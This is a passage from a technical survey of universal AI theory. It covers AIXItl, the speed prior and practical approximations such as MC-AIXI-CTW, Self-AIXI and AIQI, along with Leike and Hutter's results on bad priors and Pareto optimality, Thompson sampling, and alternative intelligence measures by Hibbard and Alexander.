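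The running time per cycle is on the order of 2ˡ · t. For l = 100, that is about 10³⁰ times t. If each candidate runs for a microsecond, a single processor needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ years for one cycle. The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and l_P is normally much larger than l because a proof about a program has to describe the program. Checking all proofs of 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Hutter mentions a related construction that removes the factor of 2ˡ but adds an even larger constant to the running time.

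AIXItl's guarantee covers only programs limited to t steps per cycle, while AIXItl itself uses about 2ˡ times as many. A program with AIXItl's own budget may well outperform it, and because AIXItl is computable, some other program has a higher Legg-Hutter score. AIXItl also fails completely in an environment that runs a copy of it and rewards every action that differs from the copy's choice. This environment is extremely slow, but its code is short because AIXItl's code consists only of fixed instructions and the numbers l, t and l_P.

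The theorem also compares agents by the reward they claim rather than the reward they earn. Suppose a candidate correctly claims 0.9 in the first cycle for a plan whose reward comes late. In the second cycle it still chooses the right action but runs out of time to justify it, so it claims 0. AIXItl then abandons the plan by switching to a rival that correctly claims 0.1. The candidate alone would have earned 0.9 on average, while AIXItl may earn only 0.1, yet the theorem ranks AIXItl at least as high.

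Hutter lists similar limitations. A program may act well but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify its actions, or its claims may be correct but have no short proof. A program may also have to continue a strategy that another program started, which is as hard as taking over someone else's chess game midway. He expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but does not prove it.

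Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows how much computing limits matter. The rule for decrypting a message from its public key has a short description, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But applying the rule means finding the prime factors of a huge number, and AIXI's definition doesn't account for the computation this takes. AIXItl could find the factors during its search for proofs, but he says no practical amount of time would be enough.

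### Weighting programs by their speed

One can give slow programs less weight instead of imposing a strict time limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a weighting, the speed prior, in 2002. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes s steps to print a string x adds 2^(−ℓ)/s to the weight of x. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps then adds about the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand. Unlike Solomonoff's weights, these are computable. After all programs have run for T steps, those that have not yet printed x can add at most 1/T in total, so the estimate has a known margin of error. An agent that uses such a mixture can find a nearly best action by a finite but very long search. The diagonal construction still defeats the predictor, but the program that generates the defeating sequence is slow, so it gets little weight.

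### How MC-AIXI-CTW plans

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation that was practical to run. This agent replaces AIXI's full search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, and the universal mixture with context-tree weighting, a fast method for predicting bits.

Full search is feasible only over a few steps. If an agent has 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each step can go in 64 ways, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible futures of eight steps. Monte Carlo tree search simulates some of these futures, one at a time, and stores what it finds in a growing tree of histories. Each simulation has four phases:

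1. Selection: starting from the present, follow the tree, choosing actions by the formula below and drawing percepts at random from the model.
2. Expansion: on reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Rollout: from there to the planning horizon, take random actions and let the model supply the percepts.
4. Backup: add up the rewards and update the average for every history along the way.

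During selection, the search takes the action a with the highest value of

V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V̂(ha) is the average total reward in the simulations that took a after history h, m is the number of steps left, and rewards lie between α and β, so the first term is the average reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. T counts simulations, and C is a constant. The second term is larger for actions that the search has seldom tried. Suppose C = 1 and the search has passed through h 100 times, choosing A 80 times with a rescaled average of 0.6 and B 20 times with a rescaled average of 0.5. The totals are 0.84 for A and 0.98 for B, so the search tries B next. Over time, the search spends most simulations on the actions that look best, but it keeps trying every action.

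The search can stop at any time and return the action with the highest average so far. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that full search would give, and the probability of choosing a worse action tends to zero. So more computing improves planning in the limit, but only relative to the model, and if the model is wrong, the action found by a longer search may not be the best one in the real environment.

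### How MC-AIXI-CTW learns

Context-tree weighting treats the history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of a percept from the bits just before it. Each model in its mixture is a binary tree that determines how far back to look. A tree may say, for example, that only the last bit matters if it was a 1, but the last two matter if it was a 0. For each such context, the model counts the bits that have followed. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another 1 the probability

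(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The mixture contains every tree up to a chosen depth D. A tree's starting weight is 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at depth D. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, as more complex environments do in AIXI's mixture.

With D = 1, there are two trees, each with a starting weight of ½. One ignores the context and the other uses the last bit. Suppose the string so far is 010101010, and the first bit serves only as context for the second. The tree that ignores context has counted four 1s and four 0s, so it gives the next 1 a probability of 0.5. The other tree has counted four 1s and no 0s after a 0, so it gives the next 1 a probability of 4.5/5, or 0.9. It predicted the earlier bits better, so it now has 70 times the weight of the first tree. The mixture's prediction is therefore about 0.89.

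The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter conference version of the work, gives the recursion that makes it unnecessary to go through them one by one:

P(n) = ½ · P_count(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

P(n) is the mixture's probability for all the bits that have followed context n, and P_count(n) is the probability from simple counting in that context. The contexts n0 and n1 extend n one bit further back. At depth D, only the counting term remains. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on one path through the tree, so at depth 32 the agent updates 33 nodes instead of an enormous number of trees.

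When adapted to an agent, the method includes action bits in the context but does not predict or count them, since the agent chooses them. The version of the agent that Veness and colleagues tested also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept. Its computing time per step does not grow as it runs, so they think running it for millions of steps is reasonable.

If such trees can describe the true environment, the average squared error in the predicted value of any fixed policy shrinks roughly as (log b)/b, where b is the number of steps. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in environments where the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited stretch of recent history and no mistake is permanent. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because the proof covers a countable class of models, while the probabilities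 in the trees' leaves can take a continuum of values.

These guarantees cover far fewer environments than AIXI's mixture contains. In rock-paper-scissors, one step takes at least six bits (two each for the action, the observation and the reward), so a depth of 32 bits covers no more than five complete steps. If the opponent's behaviour depended on a move made ten rounds ago, and the rounds since then held no trace of that move, the model could not learn this dependence however long it ran.

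The agent also has to explore differently from AIXI, because it plans over a short, fixed horizon and ignores any benefit an experiment would bring beyond that horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore make it occasionally take an action to explore.

### The nine test domains

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. It started each without a description of the rules.

| Domain | Actions | Observations | Task |
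|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 2 | 1 | Reach the rewarding cell in a row of four; every cell looks the same |
| Cheese maze | 4 | 16 | Find cheese worth 10; each move costs 1 and hitting a wall costs 10 |
| Tiger | 3 | 3 | Open the door that hides gold, not the one that hides a tiger |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 3 | The same, but stand up before opening a door and listen only while seated |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 1 | Reach one corner from a random cell; every cell looks the same |
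| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | Beat an opponent that moves at random |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 3 | Exploit a regularity in the opponent's play |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 6 | Play three-card poker against an opponent with an equilibrium strategy |
| Pac-Man | 4 | 65,536 | Eat pellets in a 17×17 maze with four ghosts, seeing only nearby clues |

Most of these problems would be easy if the agent knew the rules, but it has to learn them while planning. In the tiger problem, the agent gets a reward of 10 for finding gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the indicated door after listening once loses 6.5 on average, but opening it after two reports that agree gains 6.7. The best policy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead, which yields an average reward of about 1.08 per step. To find this policy,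 the agent has to learn how reliable the reports are, and it may lose 100 with each early mistake.

Veness and colleagues also implemented U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier algorithms that learn a model from the history, for comparison. They describe their own agent's results as encouraging. They included Pac-Man, whose best possible score is unknown, to show how the agent copes with a larger problem. Later papers that reuse some of the other domains cite the original experiments as showing that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance, given enough experience and computation.

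### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Tree search is wasteful because most of the work done for one decision is of no use for the next. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent, Self-AIXI, that learns to predict its own behaviour instead. Besides the mixture of environments ξ, it has a mixture of policies ζ, which it updates by Bayes' rule on its own past actions. It then takes the action

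aₜ = argmax{a} Q(a), where Q(a) is the value in ξ of taking a now and then acting as ζ predicts

The agent optimises only its current action and uses a self-model to predict its later ones. Because it picks the best action at each step, it does at least as well as the self-model predicted. The self-model learns from the improved actions, and the agent uses the updated model to choose its next action.

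Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI's value tends to zero as its history grows. This result covers only rewards earned late in the agent's history, so it doesn't show that Self-AIXI gets the top Legg-Hutter score, which counts rewards from the start. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI isn't computable. The proof assumes that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its self-model is not much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the agent is sensible off-policy in all but some exotic classes of environments.

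In the earlier example with three environments, suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will always take A. Over ten steps, Self-AIXI values A at 5 and trying B first at only 4.14, because it expects to go back to A even if B gives a reward of 1. AIXI values trying B first at 5.43, because it expects to keep taking B if B gives that reward. So Self-AIXI takes A, which confirms its self-model, and the same thing happens at the next step. Under geometric discounting with γ above 0.75, AIXI tries B but this Self-AIXI never does, so it does not converge to AIXI and the second condition fails.

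Catt and colleagues also tested the idea on five of the nine domains. Their version keeps the tree search but draws rollout actions from a self-model instead of choosing them at random. Both agents used 500 simulations per decision and acted for 10,000 steps. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps in four of the domains.

| Domain | MC-AIXI | With self-model |
|---|---|---|
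| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

In the fifth, Kuhn poker, the scores were 1.98 without the self-model and 1.93 with it. These figures probably include a constant added to keep rewards from being negative, since the best average against this opponent is 1/18 per round. Catt and colleagues see no significant difference in poker or rock-paper-scissors. In the cheese maze, an agent would score −1.0 by walking around without ever finding the cheese.

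The agent with the self-model reportedly approaches optimal performance in the other three domains, but in the tiger problem it earned less than half the best average reward of 1.08. In rock-paper-scissors, the best average reward is 0.25, because the opponent always plays rock again after winning with rock. The best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then play paper, which gives one sure win every four rounds on average.

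Each agent ran only once in each domain, so chance may account for part of the differences. The agents also had equal numbers of simulations, not equal computing time, and a simulation with a self-model takes more computation because the model has to predict the actions. The experiment shows that better rollouts can help when simulations are scarce, but not how either agent's score changes with the number of simulations. Catt and colleagues note that the original agent reached the optimum with more data and more computing, but since both increased, this comparison can't separate their effects.

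### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Context-tree weighting is fast because it considers only simple patterns. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues aimed to cover a much larger class of patterns. They generated data by running random programs on a universal Turing machine, and trained neural networks to predict the output. With logarithmic loss, a network's average loss on such data is lowest when its predictions match those of the mixture that produced the data. Successful training therefore moves the network towards a version of Solomonoff's predictor limited to programs that print their output within the time allowed. Running the programs is slow, but it happens only during training. Afterwards, each prediction needs only a pass through the network.

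This argument explains why more training data and larger networks should help, but it doesn't establish how much of either is enough. A trained network is also a fixed, fast program, so the diagonal construction quickly generates a sequence on which the network does no better than guessing. The network also only predicts, so an agent built on it would still need a way to choose actions. Catt and colleagues suggest using strong predictors such as large language models in Self-AIXI, but leave this to future work.

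### Predicting rewards without a model of the environment

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of the environment or of itself. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts only its return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random instead.

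The agent learns the true return for a step only after H steps, so it cannot include an up-to-date return in the history at every step. Kim and Lee solve this by using N separate predictors, with N at least as large as H. Each one adds the return to the history only at every Nth step, when the earlier returns it needs are already known. AIQI also rounds returns down to one of M levels, so that each predictor has only finitely many possible returns to predict.

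Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI with suitable settings comes within ε of the best attainable value in every environment of the class, after enough time and with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard for ε below ¼, but their result doesn't cover randomized agents such as AIQI. Catt and colleagues note that Inq, an agent that makes expeditions to gather information, meets the standard even without the margin ε. AIQI meets the looser version because it never stops exploring at random. But if a fatal action is always available, an agent that explores this way will eventually take it, and the standard does not count this or other traps as failures. Catt and colleagues mention such deaths when they explain why they compare Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than use this standard.

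Random exploration also fixes Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee agree with Cole Wyeth's earlier criticism that the original convergence proof made unjustified assumptions. If Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability τ, they can prove that it eventually comes within ε of the optimum, without assuming that it is sensible off-policy. In the example, the agent would eventually try B whatever its self-model predicted.

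AIQI's proof still requires the predictors to give some weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those probabilities depend on what AIQI does, which in turn depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. No ordinary program can replace the oracle in general, so the theorem does not provide a computable agent that does well in all computable environments.

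AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for a complete sequence of correct actions, 0.2 for a wrong first action, and 0 for a correct start followed by a mistake. A demonstrator who starts correctly finishes correctly only 10 per cent of the time, so a correct start yields 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 for a wrong one. AIQI learns these averages from the demonstrator's record and prefers the wrong start, although it could get 1 by performing the whole sequence. AIXI learns how the environment works, so it can find a better policy than the demonstrator's. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI fails in environments of this kind, whereas Hutter had shown that AIXI learns to act optimally from another policy's record whenever any policy can.

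Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, that uses context-tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, using eight random seeds for each. For each decision in rock-paper-scissors, AIQI-CTW considers 27 possible outcomes (9 return levels for each of 3 actions), while MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 800 steps (200 simulations of 4 steps each). AIQI-CTW did better on average reward for the same elapsed time in all three domains. They add that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computing.

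Part of AIQI-CTW's advantage may come from the settings. To save time, Kim and Lee cut MC-AIXI-CTW's runs to 10,000 steps, the first 5,000 of them for learning, but kept the original schedule for random exploration. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploration rate starts at 0.999 and is multiplied by 0.99999 at each decay. If it decays at every step, the agent was still choosing 95 per cent of its actions at random when the learning period ended. AIQI-CTW acted for 100,000 steps, and its exploration rate fell much faster. The experiment shows that AIQI-CTW works and makes good use of a small budget in these three domains, but not that it would still outperform MC-AIXI-CTW with a larger one.

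The tested agent also differs greatly from the one in the theorem. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 10,000 return levels, a horizon of 917 steps and at least 1,307 separate predictors, each of which learns from only one return in every 1,307 steps. Kim and Lee used 9 to 13 levels, horizons of 2 to 12 steps, and only as many predictors as steps in the horizon, without the extra predictors that the proof requires.

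## Choosing the measure by which agents are ranked

All the score comparisons so far have used the same universal machine. The machine sets the weight of each environment, and different weights may reverse the ranking of two agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed how much rankings can depend on the choice of machine, and they call their results "entirely negative".

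### Why prediction tolerates a change of machine

Suppose a second universal machine needs a 100-bit interpreter to run the first one's programs. The shortest program for any sequence is then at most 100 bits longer on the second machine. The bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor is about 0.35 per bit of program length, so it rises by at most 35, however long the sequence is.

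AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it learns only about the actions it takes. If its starting weights make it avoid an action, it may never get the data that would show the action to be good.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and any universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν with two rules:

- As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
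- Once the agent takes any other action, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

A small positive number ε sets the proportions in which they combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). The new mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight through ξ. Leike and Hutter call these weights the dogmatic prior.

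Now let AIXI use ξ′. While it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees changes their weights. Continuing with π is worth V(π, ξ | h), the value that π has in the original mixture. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ:

value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

So AIXI takes π's action whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99 per cent sure that pressing the right button would end all future reward. It therefore keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 in reward from doing so, even if the right button would in fact give ten times as much.

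The same trick works for many kinds of task. If the task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π does too, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any machine whose average winnings are above zero.

If ε is small enough, AIXI acts like π for any chosen number of steps, so its value is within any chosen margin of π's in every environment. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, AIXI can copy π exactly, so every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal mixture.

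Leike and Hutter also build a machine on which an agent with a lifetime of m steps has no reason to prefer any action. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since all combinations of these bits have equal weight, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent chooses. This machine is rather contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and the effect disappears if the agent lives longer.

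### What the dogmatic prior does to the scores

Suppose π scores 0.10 under ξ, the AIXI for ξ scores 0.60, and the two differ in their very first action. With ε = 0.01 and weights rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are roughly these:

| Agent | Score under ξ | Score under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|
| π | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AIXI for ξ | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| AIXI for ξ′ | about 0.10 | 0.10 or slightly more |

The AIXI for ξ loses all reward in ν at its first step. It still scores 0.60 in ξ, but ξ has only 1 per cent of the weight in ξ′. Under ξ′, π therefore ranks above this AIXI, the reverse of their order under ξ.

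Leike and Hutter show that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine's measure, because computable policies come arbitrarily close to the minimum and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them. They also show that any given AIXI scores close to 0 on some machine where other agents score close to 1. To build that machine, they give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Finally, they show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the top score on a suitable machine.

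### Every agent is Pareto optimal

Comparing agents by Pareto optimality requires no weights, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose a rival does better than π in some environment. Then there is a history that both can produce, after which they act differently. Let μ be an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is π's and 0 at every later step otherwise. π gets more reward than the rival in μ, so the rival does not do at least as well as π in every environment. The program for μ needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so μ is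 computable even if π is not.

An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the machine.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Even with a carefully chosen machine, AIXI can fail to become optimal. Orseau proved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed starting weights. The failure occurs because AIXI eventually stops exploring.

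Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives 0 until some unknown step k and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a weight of ½ to B giving 0 forever, ¼ to k = 1, ⅛ to k = 2, and so on. It discounts rewards with γ = 0.9. If B still gives 0, the agent loses 0.5 by pressing it instead of A. If B already gives 1, the agent gains 0.5 at that step and every later one, a discounted total of 5. Trying B again is therefore not worthwhile once the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1/11.

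If B fails at step t, this rules out every value of k up to t, and the chance that B will ever give a reward falls to 1/(2ᵗ + 1), which is 1/17 at t = 4. So after a failed attempt at step 4 or later, the agent never presses B again. If B starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent still collects 0.5 per step forever, although B would give it 1.

Different starting weights would change when the agent gives up, but it eventually gives up under any weights that include "never", because the weights have a finite total and the share left for late values of k must shrink to zero. This does not happen in some smaller classes of environments. Leike and Hutter cite Markov decision processes in which every state can always be reached, where a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead.

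### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, repair this with a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. The agent keeps the same weights as a Bayesian agent but uses them differently:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Act optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, long enough to cover nearly all the discount weight. At γ = 0.9, 44 steps cover 99 per cent of it.
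3. Update the weights and draw again.

In the example with two buttons, suppose B has failed at step 10. The chance that it will ever give a reward is now 1 in 1,025, so AIXI ignores it. About once in 1,025 draws, Thompson sampling draws an environment in which B gives a reward, so it eventually presses B again. If B then gives a reward, the agent has ruled out the possibility that it never will, and soon settles on B. The wait may be very long, however, because after a failure at step 50 the chance per draw is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

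Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value tends to zero in every environment of any countable class. The agent may still make serious mistakes, as long as their probability shrinks to zero. The proof uses on-policy learning. An environment that keeps substantial weight has a real chance of being drawn, so the agent regularly follows the policy that is optimal in that environment and observes the resulting rewards. Environments that keep substantial weight must therefore predict those rewards correctly, and a policy that is optimal in one of them is nearly optimal in the true environment.

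They also show that the average reward lost per step tends to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This means that an agent that acts as badly as possible up to step t, and optimally afterwards, can expect almost the same value from then on as one that acted well throughout. The condition is demanding under geometric discounting, because the agent doesn't look further ahead as time passes, so it has to recover faster and faster.

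Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard, which requires the gap itself to tend to zero with probability 1. Whenever it draws a wrong environment, it follows that environment's policy for a whole horizon, and in some classes this leads to infinitely many mistakes of the same size. It was not known whether any randomised agent could meet the strong standard until *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proved that Inq does so in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its horizon is bounded.

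An agent that does better in the long run can have a lower Legg-Hutter score, as an example by Leike and colleagues shows. A slot machine has 101 arms. One always pays 0.99. Of the other 100, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and all are equally likely to be the good one. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 pulls the 0.99 arm forever, because searching would lose more discounted reward than it could be expected to gain. Thompson sampling never pulls that arm, because it is not the best arm in any environment the agent could draw. Even if it draws a new environment after every step, it makes about 50 worthless pulls before it finds the arm that pays 1. After 100 steps it has earned about 50, compared with 99 for the Bayesian agent, but from then on it earns more per step. Thompson sampling therefore ranks below the Bayesian agent by Legg-Hutter score but above it by eventual performance.

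Leike and colleagues add that eventual optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them all, because any of them might hide a large reward. Thompson sampling does not lead to a best program either. When it samples from all computable environments, it approaches the optimum in every one of them. The diagonal construction shows that no agent whose action probabilities a program can calculate does this, so this form of Thompson sampling is not computable.

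### Looking for a natural machine

The dogmatic prior comes from a machine that nobody would choose in good faith. Excluding such machines requires defining which ones are natural, which is difficult. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one when it runs a random program. If a process that jumps between machines with these probabilities settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine could serve as that machine's weight. Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

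Another idea is to pick a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This excludes machines with a very complicated dogma but not those with a simple one. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The interpreter for the other direction has to describe the original machine, ε and π, and the description of π is short if π is "always press the left button". Seven extra bits raise the bound on prediction error by less than 3, but they can determine everything an agent does. The test also depends on the reference machine, which somebody has to choose too.

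Leike considers symmetric weights natural, under which an agent that acts at random scores ½. This fixes one point on the scale but does not determine the order of the other agents. A useful measure also has to favour some environments over others. If every reward is 0 or 1 and every possible assignment of rewards to histories has equal weight, the past gives no information about future rewards, and all agents score ½.

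### Wyeth's answers to the critics

Cole Wyeth replies to this and other objections in the LessWrong essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He first presented it as a set of rebuttals, but now calls that description a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough.

On bad priors, he argues that the choice of machine encodes knowledge, since how simple an idea is depends on the language used to express it. He thinks it is reasonable for an agent not to explore when it considers the risk too high. AIXI also learns from whatever actions are in its history, so its designers can correct its misconceptions by giving it a record of actions and their results, instead of leaving it to explore.

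This works well against the dogmatic prior described above. A single press of the right button followed by a positive reward in the record eliminates ν, which gave that reward a probability of 0, and leaves only ξ. But a different mixture can postpone the threat by including an environment that behaves like ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. A record of a million steps then contains no evidence against this environment. In *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad*, a LessWrong discussion of Leike and Hutter's result, one participant doubts that an agent could unlearn such a prior during training, and another comment concedes that learning from a ridiculous universal prior would take ridiculously long. For any given mixture, the weight of the threats that start after step n shrinks to zero as n grows, so a long and varied enough record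 would leave little of them, but no fixed length is enough for every mixture.

Wyeth also discusses Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior may be bad even if no one rigged the machine. Some short programs generate whole universes, and intelligent beings in them might simulate worlds like ours to manipulate whoever uses the universal prior for prediction. Wyeth at first found this argument weak, because the user would have to think it likely that it is in a simulation and also foresee how the simulators would intervene. He now finds it plausible, but considers it an unnecessarily complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration.

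He also grants that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment and that it is not a model of self-improvement. He expects that a small change to the definition could deal with the separation, and points to work such as Self-AIXI. He thinks finding out exactly where AIXI fails is a good research programme in itself.

### Ranking agents by the opponents they can predict

Another reply is to give up weighted averages. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) makes two complaints about the Legg-Hutter score. The score gives less credit for complex environments, although these are usually harder, and it counts rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence.

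Hibbard's alternative uses a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round the evader outputs a bit and the predictor guesses it, and both can see all earlier rounds. The predictor wins if, from some round on, all its guesses are right. Hibbard had shown earlier that for any computable, increasing time limit, some predictor beats every evader that keeps within the limit, and some evader beats every predictor that keeps within it.

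To turn this into a scale, Hibbard lists the primitive recursive functions, the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include n², 2ⁿ and far faster-growing functions. The time limit at level m is the largest value that any of the first m functions on the list has reached so far. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. To tell weak agents apart, he suggests starting the list with limits of 1 to 100 steps, then n, 2n and so on up to 100n steps for the nth bit.

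Under this ranking, a predictor that fails against one very fast evader scores near zero, however many slow ones it can predict. Under Legg and Hutter's ranking, by contrast, failing in one environment lowers an agent's score by at most the weight of that environment.

Hibbard proves that every agent whose computing time stays within a primitive recursive limit has a finite level, and that for every level there is such an agent that reaches it. So each of these agents, too, is outranked by another. This no longer holds if slower programs may compete. The Ackermann function is computable and eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. By Hibbard's earlier result, some computable predictor passes against every evader whose computing time stays within the Ackermann function, and so it passes every level. Another program can still defeat this predictor, but that program is too slow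 to belong to any level, so no program ranks above the predictor on Hibbard's measure.

Because the physical universe seems to contain only a finite amount of information, Hibbard also gives a version of the measure for machines with finitely many internal states. An agent's level is the largest m for which it learns to predict every evader with up to m states, and agents on the same level are ranked by how quickly they learn. An agent can reach level m by simulating all these evaders and predicting with the first one on its list that matches its opponent's moves so far. The number of possible rule tables grows from 256 for two states to about 10²⁶ for ten. Every finite-state agent has a finite level, and for every level there is an agent that reaches it.

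The order of the functions on the list is also a choice. Suppose agent A passes against all evaders within a time limit f but not all those within g, and agent B does the reverse. A ranks higher if f comes first on the list, and B ranks higher if g does.

Samuel Alexander and Hibbard take up this problem in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). They split the measure into two ideas: judging agents by how fast the running times of the opponents they defeat can grow, and a "somewhat arbitrary" way of measuring that growth. They keep the first idea and survey other ways to carry out the second, each of which produces a different kind of ranking:

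- Big-O notation ignores constant factors, so 3n² and 100n² count as the same rate of growth. It sorts agents into classes instead of giving them numbers. Some functions overtake each other infinitely often, so two classes need not have an order.
- Majorization hierarchies are sequences of functions in which each eventually outgrows all the earlier ones. An agent's rank is its position in the sequence, and the sequence can continue beyond all the finite positions.
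- The hyperreal and surreal numbers include infinite numbers of different sizes. They allow a measure to give agents infinite scores and still compare them.

Alexander's earlier paper, *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents without scoring them first. It treats the comparison as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more there. A simple majority would not work, because there are infinitely many voters and majorities can form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An ultrafilter avoids both problems. It is a rule that declares some sets of voters decisive. For any set, either it or its complement is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. If A beats B in one decisive set and B beats C in another, A beats C in the overlap, so the order has no cycles.

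One can choose an ultrafilter in which no finite set is decisive, so that results in a few simple environments don't affect the ranking. The ranking then needs no weights, and therefore no universal machine, but it depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. If A earns more in infinitely many environments and B earns more in infinitely many others, A ranks first under some ultrafilters of this kind and B under others.

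### What survives a change of machine

Whichever universal machine defines the Legg-Hutter score, for every program there is another that scores higher. The proof requires only that the agent has an infinite lifetime with discounted rewards and that every computable environment has positive weight.

The order of the agents depends on how the environments are weighted. For any two deterministic agents with different scores, enough weight on the environment from the proof about Pareto optimality puts the lower-ranked agent ahead. Since their scores differ, there must be a history that both can produce and after which they act differently. The environment replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the lower-ranked agent's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. If γ = 0.9 and the agents first differ at step 10, about 39 per cent of the discount weight falls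 on step 10 and later. Giving the environment a weight of 0.8 then puts the lower-ranked agent ahead by more than 0.1, even if it gets no reward and the other agent gets the maximum in every other environment.

Every change from one agent to a higher-ranked one, including the change from any program to AIXI, raises the score on one reference machine but lowers it on another.

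## Setting two agents against each other

A match between two agents doesn't require a universal machine to weight environments, because each agent's environment is the game plus the other agent. But how much an agent can win depends on the game as well as on the two agents.

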